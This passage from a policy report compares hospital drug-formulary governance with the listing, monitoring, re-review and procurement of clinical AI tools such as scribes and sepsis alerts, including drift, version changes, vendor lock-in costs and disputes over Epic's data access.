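Of the four lists, only Germany's clearly depends on performance, meaning that a product can be excluded if it doesn't work. Sixteen apps lost their place on it after they failed to prove a benefit.

| List | Who checks | What they check | What local bodies still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Procurement team | Whether the documents are complete | All assurance, and the purchase |
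| New Zealand | Expert group | The applicant's account of testing, safety, fairness and privacy | Approve and buy the tool |
| Ontario | Purchasing agency and medical evaluators | Notes from two recordings, and vendors' statements | Choose a scribe and review its notes |
| Germany | Regulator | A comparative study | Decide whether an app suits the patient |

England's registry checks paperwork, and NHS England is open about this, but a busy practice manager may see a national list and assume that somebody has tested the products. Ontario did test performance but gave the results almost no weight, so in effect it also selected products on paperwork, and it sometimes accepted a promise in place of a document. New Zealand is in between. Its experts can refuse a tool they find unconvincing, but they mostly judge what applicants tell them, and Health New Zealand's pages on endorsed tools give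 no accuracy figures.

Experience with drugs suggests that a national list saves local committees work when they can trust the review behind it. None of the three scribe lists offers such a review yet. A careful hospital in England or Ontario would therefore have to repeat most of the assessment, though some hospitals might skip it because the scribe is on the list.

A national body could fix much of this cheaply, because scribes are far easier to test than drugs. It could itself record 300 simulated consultations with a range of accents, illnesses and background noise, and play them to every scribe. With the 30 suppliers on England's registry, that would produce 9,000 notes. If a clinician took five minutes to check each one, the checking would take 750 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. The body would have to publish each scribe's results but keep the recordings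 secret, so that suppliers couldn't tune their scribes to them. Hospitals would then only need to check what a national test can't, such as whether the scribe works with their records system and handles the way their patients speak.

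## Monitoring, re-review and removal

The national scribe lists mostly control which products get in. A hospital also needs to find out when a listed product has become unsafe or outdated, and remove it. Drug committees have established ways to do this, but these methods depend on the drug itself staying the same.

### Side effects, audits and annual reviews

A drug's trials can't reveal all its side effects. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) points out that these trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants and often leave out people with several illnesses. A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people.

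Regulators therefore collect reports after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers can all report a suspected reaction, for instance to the FDA's MedWatch programme. Each report describes the patient, the reaction, the dose and batch of the drug, and any other drugs the patient was taking. Analysts use a standard dictionary of medical terms to count the same reaction under one name.

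A report shows only that someone suspects the drug caused a reaction. Doctors can check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug, and occasionally whether it returns when the patient starts again. Experts then grade the link on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely". If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator changes the drug's label or takes the drug off the market.

Hospitals also audit how their own doctors use a drug. These audits, which pharmacists call medication-use evaluations, can uncover lapses such as ordering restricted antimicrobials without documented approval.

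The Joint Commission requires hospitals to review their formularies every year for efficacy and safety but offers little guidance on how to do it, according to Sheldon, Kostrzewa and colleagues (2022) in *Use of an Innovative Pharmaceutical Class Scoring Tool*. Their health system, Froedtert in Wisconsin, surveyed others in 2018, and 19 of the 33 that replied reviewed their whole formulary every year. The rest reviewed some drug classes on a schedule and others when a problem with safety, cost or usage came up. Some committees also limit how often they reopen a decision. Intermountain Healthcare tells manufacturers in *For Pharmacy Suppliers* that its committee won't reconsider a drug for two years unless the drug's safety or efficacy changes significantly.

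### How often committees remove drugs

No national figure shows how many drugs hospitals remove, but individual reviews give some idea. Sheldon and colleagues report that one health system took a year to review all 17 classes on its formulary, removing 15 drugs and adding three. A South African provincial committee removed 71 items and added 46, leaving 366 on its list, according to *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*. The removals made up about 18% of the previous list. One of the drugs removed, cimetidine, cost more than a similar drug and interacted with many others. District hospitals in the same province sometimes removed a drug simply because doctors had almost stopped prescribing it.

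These examples probably overstate how often drugs are removed, because a committee that has just removed many drugs has more to write about than one that changed nothing. They do show that removal can be a routine part of keeping a formulary, even without a scandal.

Removing a drug also has a quick effect. A hospital formulary in north-western Spain dropped two of its four heparins, which prevent blood clots. Hospital use of the two drugs fell immediately, by 67% and 73%, according to *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines*. The doctors still had a close substitute, so they lost little by switching. But a hospital that removes an AI tool may have to pay for a replacement and retrain its staff.

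### NICE's plan to withdraw old approvals

National bodies have found it harder to remove products. In July 2025 the trade journal HSJ reported that, under the government's ten-year plan, NICE would withdraw its backing from drugs and other treatments that had become poor value. The NHS would then no longer have a legal duty to supply them. Until then, NICE had left its approvals in place even when its own guidelines no longer recommended the treatment.

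NICE has approved hundreds of products since 1999, and HSJ understood that NICE could retire scores of them over the next few years. NICE had long wanted this power, but lobbying by drug and device companies had persuaded earlier governments not to grant it. HSJ's sources described the industry as "incandescent" about the new plan.

NICE has moved cautiously since then. In the March 2026 edition of its manual, the grounds for withdrawing guidance include doubts about safety, loss of regulatory approval and a change in accepted practice. Poor value is not on the list, although a committee can update its guidance if the economic case changes, and could then stop recommending the product. In one case, open for comment until January 2026, NICE proposed withdrawing guidance on the uncontroversial ground that the drug had left the market or lost its approval.

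By May 2026, NICE had tested a way to retire guidance and had considered 413 appraisals for merging into its broader clinical guidelines, according to its *Integrated Performance Report* (2026). But the July edition still lists agreeing on an approach to archiving as a next step. The May report also warns that NICE may lack the resources to keep reviewing its guidance, particularly on products other than medicines, which include AI tools and have no dedicated funding for this work.

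### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 Peter Embi, a physician who studies health data, proposed extending pharmacovigilance to the harms that algorithms cause in health care, and called this "algorithmovigilance". Balendran and colleagues later compared the two fields practice by practice.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Study after approval | Follow larger and more varied groups of patients | Test on later data and in other hospitals, and study the effect on staff |
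| Case reports | Record the patient, reaction, dose and batch | Record the patient, error, software version, equipment and events leading up to it |
| Common terms | Use a shared medical dictionary | Agree on terms for describing data and models |
| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again | Reproduce the error, then test each component |
| Telling users | List side effects by severity and frequency | List known errors, and the patients for whom the tool works less well |

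Finding the cause of a problem could be easier for software than for drugs. Giving a patient a suspect drug again may hurt them, whereas a hospital can rerun a scan through an image reader if it has kept the scan and still has access to the same version of the software. This is harder with a chatbot that the supplier runs on its own computers, because the old version may be gone and even the same version can answer differently each time.

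Reporting is likely to work less well for AI than for drugs. Patients can see a rash, but they usually don't know that a risk score played a part in their care. Clinicians may not know either, or may blame themselves for the error. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, expect AI-related events to be under-reported for these reasons. Reports are especially unlikely to reveal the patients a tool fails to flag.

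Balendran and colleagues also warn against switching off a faulty tool without trying to correct it, since that can disrupt work that depends on it. Doctors can't repair a drug, so drug committees have no equivalent option. But the risk of disruption is as much a reason to have a backup procedure as to keep the tool running during repairs.

### Changing patients and changing software

The fourth condition at the start of the report was that the product stays the same after listing. An AI tool can fail this condition because the supplier changes the software. Its performance can also drift, which means it changes while the software stays the same, if the patients or the way staff record their care become different from its training data.

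In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the original Epic sepsis model. Nobody had altered it, but Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Most drift is probably slower and harder to notice, as when a hospital opens a new ward or changes how nurses enter blood pressure.

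*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company Canvas Medical, shows how much an update can matter. The researchers tested seven versions of the company's scribe, Hyperscribe, which relies on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each version on the same 823 cases and scored the notes against criteria that clinicians had written. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% across the first four versions, despite changes to the scribe's instructions and design. It rose to 95% in the fifth version, when the company moved to newer language models. The lower quartile rose even more, from 50–58% to about 81%.

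This update made the scribe much better, but if a committee had listed "Hyperscribe" on the evidence for version four, its listing would have described a different product. An update could also make a tool worse for some patients while raising its average score. The part that mattered most came from outside companies, which revise their models on their own schedules.

### Change control plans and what hospitals are told

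The FDA can approve future changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, each plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an image reader on scans from a new type of scanner and set the accuracy the new version must reach. The advance approval doesn't cover a version that fails the planned test or a change outside the plan.

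The guidance recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. It also recommends that manufacturers update the labelling as they make changes and explain how they will inform users. A hospital can therefore learn that a version has changed and roughly how, but not necessarily whether the new version works as well on its own patients.

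These plans apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices, which leaves out many scribes and chatbots. For those, the hospital depends on its contract with the supplier. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require suppliers to highlight any new version that could affect patient safety, and to disclose when they add AI to an existing product. The supplier still judges which changes could affect safety, so a hospital would be safer asking for notice of every change to the underlying model, along with the supplier's test results.

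In England, NICE planned in July 2026 to draft an approach to evaluating "dynamic AI technology". Until it has one, its manual deals with new versions mainly by keeping the guidance accurate. If a new version comes out while the guidance is still valid, NICE may publish a technical supplement giving the new version's specification, regulatory status and price. The supplement doesn't assess whether the new version performs as well as the old one, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

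### How many alerts a hospital has to check

A hospital can monitor a tool by having clinicians review a sample of its alerts. At the invented referral hospital described earlier, 47% of alerts were correct. If that positive predictive value fell to 35%, staff would get nearly two false alerts for every correct one, up from about one. The hospital would want to know about such a drop, but some of the difference between any two samples is due to chance.

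Researchers usually design such a comparison so that it has only a 5% chance of finding a difference when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of alerts to review in each period, before and after, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.47 − 0.35)² ≈ 260

At 20 alerts a week, collecting enough alerts to detect the change takes 13 weeks before it and 13 weeks after. Detection takes far longer if the change is smaller, or if a small hospital gets only five alerts a week.

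| Positive predictive value falls from 47% to | Alerts to review in each period | Weeks per period at 20 alerts a week | Weeks per period at 5 alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 3 | 9 |
| 35% | 260 | 13 | 52 |
| 42% | 1,550 | 78 | 310 |

So reviewing alerts is a good way to discover that a tool has broken, but a slow way to discover that it has become somewhat worse. If the supplier releases a new version every quarter, the busier hospital will finish checking one just as the next arrives. The small hospital will need a year to check each version and will never catch up.

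Even a clear result doesn't show what went wrong. The tool might be raising more false alarms than it used to, or the condition might have become rarer. A fall from 10% of patients to about 6% would produce the same result. If the condition has become rarer, retraining the model would be the wrong response. The hospital might instead raise the alert threshold or stop using the tool on low-risk wards.

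Some checks are faster because they don't need a clinician. A computer can count alerts each day, or compare this month's patients with last year's, and warn staff about a sudden change. Balendran and colleagues note that most current monitoring is of this statistical kind, and often automated. It would have worked well for detecting a shock like Covid-19, but it can't detect whether nurses have started ignoring the alerts.

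### What hospitals do, and what it costs

Staff at Duke Health, in North Carolina, can flag that an AI tool was involved when they report a safety problem through the existing reporting system. Four people then join the usual investigation: a clinician with AI expertise, a member of the AI governance team, the person responsible for the tool's clinical use and the person responsible for its model. Duke records other complaints separately, such as that a tool is awkward to use, and tracks both kinds of report on dashboards.

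Joyce and colleagues, one of whom heads that programme, recommend that hospitals set limits in advance for errors and drift, and decide what staff will do if a tool exceeds them, including how to carry on without it. They also want hospitals to review a tool again after significant changes, and to replace the person responsible for it when that person leaves. These measures are sensible, but the paper gives no figures on how many problems Duke's flag has caught or what the programme costs.

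Examples of removal are also rare. UW Health retired two of its early tools, and Michigan's suspension of the sepsis model is the best-known case of a hospital switching one off because of drift. Other removals may not have been publicized, so these examples can't show whether hospitals remove AI tools more or less often than drugs.

Checking alerts gives some idea of the staff time needed. If a clinician took ten minutes to review each one, checking 260 alerts every quarter would take about 173 hours a year. A hospital with 20 such tools would need nearly 3,500 hours, or about two clinicians reviewing alerts full-time. The ten minutes is an assumption. A clear-cut alert might take two minutes, but a difficult sepsis case could easily take more than ten.

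Canvas Medical's figures show how much time and money a supplier may need to spend on this work. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing and checking the scoring criteria. Testing a new version then cost about $3,600 in computing, Shah and colleagues report. The company also used clinicians' complaints. After one clinician found that the scribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient describing them, the developers changed its instructions to distinguish between speakers. Error reports fell from 79% of feedback in September to 30% in December. This is encouraging, but it is based on 107 comments on the company's own product, and users may have stopped reporting faults they had got used to.

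### ECRI's reporting network and its work with the FDA

A single hospital may see a rare error only once. Drug regulators therefore combine reports from everywhere, and ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates patient safety, is trying to do the same for AI. It has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors involving AI, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a public warning if the problem could affect others.

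ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey is small and doesn't show how often AI tools make mistakes, but the share who were unsure suggests that voluntary reports will miss many errors.

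Reports also can't show an error rate unless someone knows how often people used the tool. Drug regulators have always had this problem. Software could partly solve it, because a supplier can count every note or alert its product generates. ECRI could calculate rates if suppliers shared those counts.

In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. The reporting network had begun to receive AI reports by then. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. In an operating theatre, the person who overrides the software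 on the spot may not be the one who can suspend it across the department or decide that it is safe to turn back on.

### Listing a version and setting an expiry date

The comparison with drugs suggests that an AI list should name the version of each tool, as a report of a drug reaction names the batch. Staff could then tell which version the committee had reviewed and link any errors to it. If version 4.2 caused problems that version 4.1 hadn't, the hospital could ask to go back to 4.1.

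Applied literally, though, the rule wouldn't work for many tools. A supplier that runs its software centrally may move every customer to the new version on the same night, and a hospital can't delay an urgent security fix until its committee meets. A better rule would borrow from the FDA's change control plans. The listing would name the version and state which changes, such as a new screen layout, the supplier may make just by notifying the hospital. A different underlying model, a new group of patients or a new use would need another review. The hospital would have to get the supplier to agree to this before signing the contract.

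An expiry date would deal with tools that nobody gets round to reviewing. A drug normally stays on a formulary until someone argues for its removal, and NICE has found that this can be hard to argue once companies depend on the approval. If a listing ended after two years, the person responsible for the tool would have to show that it was still accurate and still used. Germany's time-limited listings for health apps led to removals, although some apps stayed listed well past their deadlines.

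Expiry dates have their own risks. A useful tool could lose its listing because somebody forgot to submit a form, and a hospital that can't manage without a tool will probably renew its listing whatever the evidence shows. The hospital should warn the person responsible several months before a listing expires, and set the length of the listing according to the tool's risk. One year might suit a sepsis alert, and three years might suit software that only sorts messages. No published study has tested either rule in a hospital, so we can only infer the case for both from drugs and Germany's apps.

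### Whether re-review would swamp committees

Committees may not have time for all this. If a hospital had 20 AI tools and each changed four times a year, its committee would have 80 updates a year to review. UCSF's drug committee meets for 85 minutes a month, or 17 hours a year. An AI committee with the same schedule would have less than 13 minutes for each update, even if it reviewed no new tools. NICE has far more staff than any hospital committee, but it acknowledges that it can't keep all of its more than 27,000 recommendations up to date, and its annual report describes a board that chooses priorities.

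Drug committees faced a smaller version of this problem and responded by reviewing some drugs more closely than others. Froedtert scores each class of drug on safety reports, new evidence, price changes and how much the hospital uses it, then reviews the highest-scoring classes in depth. In the first trial, Sheldon and colleagues reviewed only the top class, corticosteroids, and the bottom class. The corticosteroid review led to two formulary changes and the other led to none, but two classes make a weak test. The scoring also produced some odd rankings. Intravenous nutrients ranked highest for new evidence because a search for "amino acids" picked up thousands of unrelated papers.

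Another hospital reviewed only eight drug classes in depth, plus its little-used drugs, and still made 81 changes. An AI committee could likewise concentrate on tools that had a new underlying model, a series of complaints or a sudden change in the number of alerts. Staff would handle the other tools and bring only exceptions to a meeting.

Hospitals can also check most updates by running the new version on a fixed set of test cases and comparing the results with the old version's, without asking a committee to reconsider the whole case for the tool. Canvas Medical's experience suggests this is practical once the test cases exist, though few hospitals could spare 919 hours of clinicians' time to write them. As with the shared test for scribes suggested earlier, a national body could write the cases once and rerun them at every update. Hospitals could then spend their clinicians' time on the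 few tools that could do serious harm.

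## Contracts and lock-in

A hospital that can do without a product has a strong bargaining position, because the supplier will sell nothing there if the committee lists a rival. The threat is believable only if the hospital can switch products cheaply, the fifth condition at the start of the report. Drugs often meet that condition. A hospital choosing its first AI scribe can bargain the same way, but once hundreds of staff use the scribe every day, the supplier knows that leaving would be expensive.

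### Discounts, rebates and bundles

Drug companies give discounts when they have competition. In Austrian hospitals, prices fell below the official level whenever another drug could do the same job, according to *The role of discounts and loss leaders in medicine procurement*. Suppliers also paid hospitals year-end rebates based on how much the hospitals had bought. Austria lets companies give hospitals drugs for free, which the UK and several other countries forbid. A company may gain from giving a drug away if patients stay on it after they go home.

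A buyer can get a lower price by promising all its business to one supplier. Indonesia began buying medicines for its public health system this way in 2014, through auctions with a single winner. The price of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, fell 84%, from 440 rupiah a tablet in 2013 to 70 rupiah by 2022. Pisani, Dewi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in Price of Cardiovascular and Diabetes Medicine in Indonesia*, tested 204 samples of five common medicines, including free ones from public clinics, and found that all met the quality standards. But prices fell so far that one multinational company left the market, and a buyer with fewer bidders has less bargaining power at the next auction.

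Some rebates depend on a drug's share of the buyer's business, which can make it expensive to use a cheaper rival. Suppose a hospital buys £500,000 worth of a drug each year, and the maker refunds 10% if the hospital uses it for at least 90% of patients who need that type of drug. The hospital pays £450,000 after the refund. If it moved a fifth of the patients on the drug to a rival that costs 25% less, it would pay £75,000 for the rival and £400,000 for the original, with no refund, so its bill would rise by £25,000.

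Bundles have the same effect across different types of drug. Parrish gives the example of a company that makes a stomach-acid drug and might include its blood-pressure drug in the same contract to increase sales. A rival that makes only a blood-pressure drug then has to compensate the buyer for losing the discount on both.

Bundled rebates can keep a competitor off a list. The drug company Amgen offered large rebates on two popular drugs for arthritis and psoriasis, but only to buyers that also chose its cholesterol drug, Repatha. In May 2025 a US jury found that Amgen had broken antitrust law by using these rebates to stop a rival drug, Regeneron's Praluent, from competing. The jury awarded Regeneron nearly $407 million (Bloomberg Law, *Regeneron Wins $407 Million Antitrust Verdict Against Amgen*, 2025), and a judge later confirmed the verdict. PYMNTS suggests that Repatha cost nearly twice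 as much as Praluent, though its wording is ambiguous. Amgen said it had competed fairly and that Regeneron had had every opportunity to do the same (Fierce Pharma, *Amgen could owe Regeneron more than $400M after defeat*).

That case, like most of the evidence on this problem, concerned American insurers' lists. *Modeling the Effects of Formulary Exclusions* argues that the companies running these lists now exclude drugs for their own financial gain, and that many of the substitutes are not equivalent. Outsiders struggle to check such claims because prices after rebates are confidential, as *Negotiating Medicare Drug Prices* points out. Hospitals sign similar contracts, but these sources don't show how often the terms keep a better drug off a hospital's formulary.

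### How a Spanish hospital replaced an inhaler

A hospital that buys almost all of one type of drug from a single company may still find it easy to leave that company. In January 2015, the Spanish hospital that dropped two of its heparins also dropped one of its two combination inhalers, which contain a steroid and a drug that opens the airways. Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and Figueiras (2020) studied the effects in *Impact of a change of bronchodilator medications in a hospital drug formulary*.

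The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of monthly figures before and after a change. The data covered the 13 months before the hospital dropped the inhaler and the 35 months after. A similar health area nearby kept both inhalers, so the researchers could account for anything that affected the whole region, such as advertising or new products.

Doctors followed the new list almost completely. Hospital use of the dropped inhaler immediately fell by about 95%, while use of the other rose by 173% (95% confidence interval 47% to 299%). The average cost of a daily dose of these inhalers fell by 76% (69% to 83%).

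The hospital switched to a cheaper product and probably also got a lower price. In Spanish pharmacies in 2015, a daily dose of the dropped inhaler cost €2.47 and the retained one €1.14, so a complete switch at those prices would have cut the cost by only 54%. Spanish hospitals negotiate their own prices, and this hospital's cost per dose eventually fell almost to zero, which did not happen in the comparison area. The study doesn't separate the effect of a lower price from that of the switch.

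The total saving was just €27,564, or about €9,500 a year, but it was still worthwhile because changing a formulary costs almost nothing, according to Vázquez-Mourelle and colleagues. If the supplier had later raised its price, the hospital could presumably have switched back just as quickly. The study covers one type of drug in one hospital, so lock-in may be stronger for drugs that need special equipment or gradual dose changes.

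### The cost of replacing an AI tool

Changing supplier means repeating much of the set-up work, which *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) lists among the hidden costs of AI tools. A hospital is therefore unlikely to replace a tool to save €9,500 a year. The table gives an invented example.

| Task | What the hospital has to do | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Connect the new tool to the patient record and other systems | £70,000 |
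| Local validation | Test it on the hospital's own patients and set the alert threshold | £40,000 |
| Training | Teach staff to use it and learn where it makes mistakes | £50,000 |
| Data transfer | Move templates, settings and past results out of the old tool | £15,000 |
| Contract exit | Pay fees still due, or pay for both tools while they overlap | £25,000 |
| Total | | £200,000 |

Suppose a rival tool would be worth £50,000 a year more to the hospital than its present one, through a lower price, better results or both. The hospital pays the £200,000 now but receives the benefits later, so it should discount them. At 3.5% a year, a benefit of £50,000 in a year's time is worth about £48,300 today. If the hospital would use the rival for T years, the benefits are worth:

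£50,000 × (1 − 1.035⁻ᵀ) ÷ 0.035

| Years of use | Value of the benefits today | Gain or loss from switching | Yearly benefit needed to justify switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £48,000 | −£152,000 | £207,000 |
| 3 | £140,000 | −£60,000 | £71,000 |
| 5 | £226,000 | +£26,000 | £44,000 |
| 10 | £416,000 | +£216,000 | £24,000 |

The hospital should switch if it expects to use the rival tool for ten years, but keep its current tool if it would use the rival for only three.

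Rapid progress in AI can make lock-in worse by shortening product lives. If another product will overtake the rival in three years, the hospital has only three years to recover the £200,000 it would spend on switching. Lock-in also gets worse if the present supplier is likely to catch up, because the hospital would soon have got the improvement without moving.

This also gives the present supplier room to raise its price. Over three years, it could charge nearly £71,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the hospital would save money by leaving. Over ten years, that margin falls to about £24,000 a year.

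The hospital may still be able to switch later. If its tool didn't improve, and in three years' time a new rival was worth £100,000 a year more, three years' use of the rival would return £280,000 and the hospital should switch, having skipped one generation of products. But the current supplier can prevent this by improving its tool just enough to keep the gap below £71,000 a year.

Replacing a tool may also become cheaper. In *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (Axios, 2026), Michael Hasselberg, the chief transformation and digital officer at Nebraska Medicine, said it had never been easier for a health system with its own data scientists and engineers to build AI tools. If such staff could cut the cost of switching from £200,000 to £100,000, a three-year benefit of £140,000 would justify the switch. A small hospital without those staff would still face the full cost.

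### The advantage of record-system vendors

The company that supplies a hospital's electronic records can often avoid much of this cost because it already has the data and a contract, and staff already use its software. A hospital can sometimes turn on one of the supplier's AI tools with little more than a change of settings, but it has to connect an outside company's tool first.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, says many hospitals call themselves "Epic-first", meaning they try Epic's AI before anyone else's. In *Damn it, they’re good*, he quotes an administrator who would choose a B-grade Epic tool over a rival's A-minus one. That could be sensible if the rival's advantage is too small to justify the cost of connecting it. Hospitals also expect Epic to be in business in five years, which a start-up can't promise. Wachter advises three companies that may compete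 with Epic, but he also uses Epic's system at work and praises the company.

In a 2025 survey of 233 US health systems, 80% said existing vendors and their partners had a significant advantage over newcomers trying to pilot AI, and 70% were more comfortable sharing data with existing partners, according to *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Actual use is more mixed. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 round of the national survey, in which hospitals could name more than one source of AI.

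| Source of the hospital's AI | Hospitals using predictive AI | Hospitals using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Record-system vendor | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

Record vendors do best with tools that must work closely with the patient record. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied solely on their record vendor. But 73% of those using AI to help read medical images got it only from other sources. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic's records were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to use their record vendor's AI.

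These results show that record vendors haven't shut out their competitors. But the survey ran from April to October 2025, before Epic introduced its own scribe in February 2026. Scribes were the most common use of AI in the survey, at 73% of hospitals. Epic had worked with two outside scribe companies and invested in one of them, Abridge. Both now compete with a scribe built into Epic's record.

Epic unveiled its scribe about six months before the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Wachter says such early announcements freeze much of the market because hospitals wait for Epic's version. Epic also sells some of its AI tools together for a single price, undercutting companies that sell only one. This resembles a drug bundle, except that the hospital can't easily replace the main product, its record system. In *A problem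 of Epic proportion*, Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) estimate that changing record systems would cost a large health system from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion.

### Complaints about access to records

An outside company's AI tool often needs data from the patient record. A record vendor that sells a competing tool may have a reason to make that data slow or expensive to get. Several companies and officials accuse Epic of doing this, although the main cases are more about access to records and other software than about AI.

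Particle Health, which competes with Epic to supply software that insurers use to review records, sued Epic for blocking its access to data. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but let it pursue others, including monopolisation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). The ruling doesn't establish that Epic broke the law. Epic said that most of the claims had failed and that it had acted on legitimate concerns about privacy and security, PYMNTS reports.

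Another company, CureIS, alleges that Epic requires customers to use its own version of a product whenever one exists. According to WPR, CureIS also accuses Epic of telling customers that it would soon have a competing product when it had no such plan. Epic replied that it believes in "free and fair competition".

Texas sued Epic in December 2025, accusing it of delaying or refusing rivals' access to records and of charging penalty fees to customers who switch to competing applications, according to a summary by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. Such fees would add to the cost of leaving. In August, Godoy (2026) reported in *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how Epic grants or withholds access to data, citing two unnamed sources. The commission declined to comment.

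Epic denies wrongdoing and says hospitals control access to their patients' records. In a separate lawsuit, it argued that antitrust law doesn't require a company to design products that help its competitors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic files motion to dismiss disability access lawsuit*. Abulibdeh and colleagues strongly criticize Epic but acknowledge that its customers are generally satisfied and that any complex business software is expensive to replace.

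A hospital can deal with this risk without waiting for the courts. Before it buys an outside tool, it can ask both companies to say in writing what data the tool will receive, how soon and at what price.

### What could reduce lock-in, and what it would cost

Short contracts are the simplest remedy, but they may achieve little. In the invented example, a short contract could avoid the £25,000 exit cost, but the hospital would still have to pay for integration, testing and training. The supplier might also withdraw its discount for longer commitments. If that added £10,000 a year to the price, the hospital would lose £28,000 over three years, more than it saved. A short contract also gives the supplier more chances to raise its price.

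Exit clauses are probably better value. The contract could require the supplier to hand over the hospital's data in a usable format, help with the move and charge no leaving fee if the tool fails an agreed performance test. It should also limit price rises at renewal, because the hospital will be in a weaker bargaining position by then. The supplier will probably want a higher price for these terms, and a small company may be unable to offer them.

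Standard interfaces are common technical rules for exchanging data, which let one connection to the patient record serve tools from different companies. They reduce the cost of integration, the largest cost in the example. Richwine and colleagues think that better interfaces could also help other companies compete with record vendors. If an interface cut the cost of integration from £70,000 to £20,000, switching would cost £150,000, still more than the £140,000 that the rival returns in three years. An exit clause that saved another £25,000 would reduce the cost of switching to £125,000, and the hospital would gain £15,000 by moving.

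A single hospital can't set an industry standard. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that Epic supports FHIR, the main standard, but that its data still moves more smoothly between Epic hospitals than to other vendors' systems. They contrast this with the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme that makes data exchange and portability compulsory. Under a similar rule, record vendors would have to pay for the engineering and would probably pass some of the cost on. Hospitals would have to check more outside software that can read patients' records.

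A hospital could instead use two suppliers. It would have to integrate and test the second tool in advance, at a cost of £110,000 in the example, even if it never moved everyone to it. It might also lose a volume discount, and doctors who worked in two departments would have to learn both tools. In return, it could move the remaining staff much more cheaply if the first supplier raised its price or released a bad update. This may be worthwhile for an essential tool in a large hospital, but is probably too expensive for a small one.

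A national list with several suppliers avoids some of this duplication, because one body can negotiate the contracts for every hospital. New Zealand's move from one scribe to a panel should give its hospitals more choice. But each hospital would still have to connect a new scribe and train its staff, and suppliers have less reason to offer large discounts if the hospitals divide their business among them.

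None of these remedies preserves what staff have learned about the old tool. Doctors learn what a tool tends to miss and how to correct its drafts, and they have to start again with a new one. A hospital can limit the disruption by changing one department at a time, although it then pays for both tools for longer. It should include that cost when it first compares suppliers, before it commits to one.

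## What happens when the patient leaves hospital

A hospital that compares suppliers mostly counts its own costs, but its patients soon return to the care of a family doctor and a pharmacy that may use different products. Researchers have measured the errors and extra spending this can cause with drugs, but they have measured much less for AI tools, so much of the comparison is inference.

### One patient's cholesterol drug

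Suppose a woman takes 20 mg of simvastatin a day to lower her cholesterol. She goes into hospital with pneumonia, and the hospital's formulary has only pravastatin, another statin. The equivalent dose of pravastatin is 40 mg, so if a doctor copies the 20 mg from her old prescription, she gets half of what she should.

The doctor should switch her back when she leaves, but may continue the pravastatin because it is on the hospital chart. She might then take both the pravastatin and the simvastatin she still has at home. Or the doctor may leave statins off her discharge list because hospital staff stopped her simvastatin on admission and didn't restart it.

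Wang, Fogerty and Horwitz (2017), in *Effect of therapeutic interchange on medication reconciliation during hospitalization and upon discharge*, looked for such errors in the charts of 303 patients at Yale-New Haven Hospital. The patients were all 65 or older and had come in between May 2009 and April 2010 with heart failure, pneumonia or a suddenly reduced blood supply to the heart. Together they took 555 drugs from six classes that hospitals often interchange, such as statins and stomach-acid drugs.

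Doctors swapped 244 of these drugs (44%) for one on the hospital's formulary, which affected 64% of the patients. In 78 of the swaps (32%), the new dose or frequency didn't match the old one and the chart contained no explanation. Most of these suspected errors involved statins. Only three of the suspected errors continued after discharge, but new errors arose at that point.

| Suspected error at discharge | Swapped drugs (244) | Other drugs (311) |
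|---|---|---|
| Patient sent home on a different drug of the same class | 15 | 5 |
| Patient sent home on two drugs of the same class | 3 | 1 |
| Home drug left out | 6 | 4 |
| Other, such as a wrong dose | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 28 (11.5%) | 13 (4.2%) |

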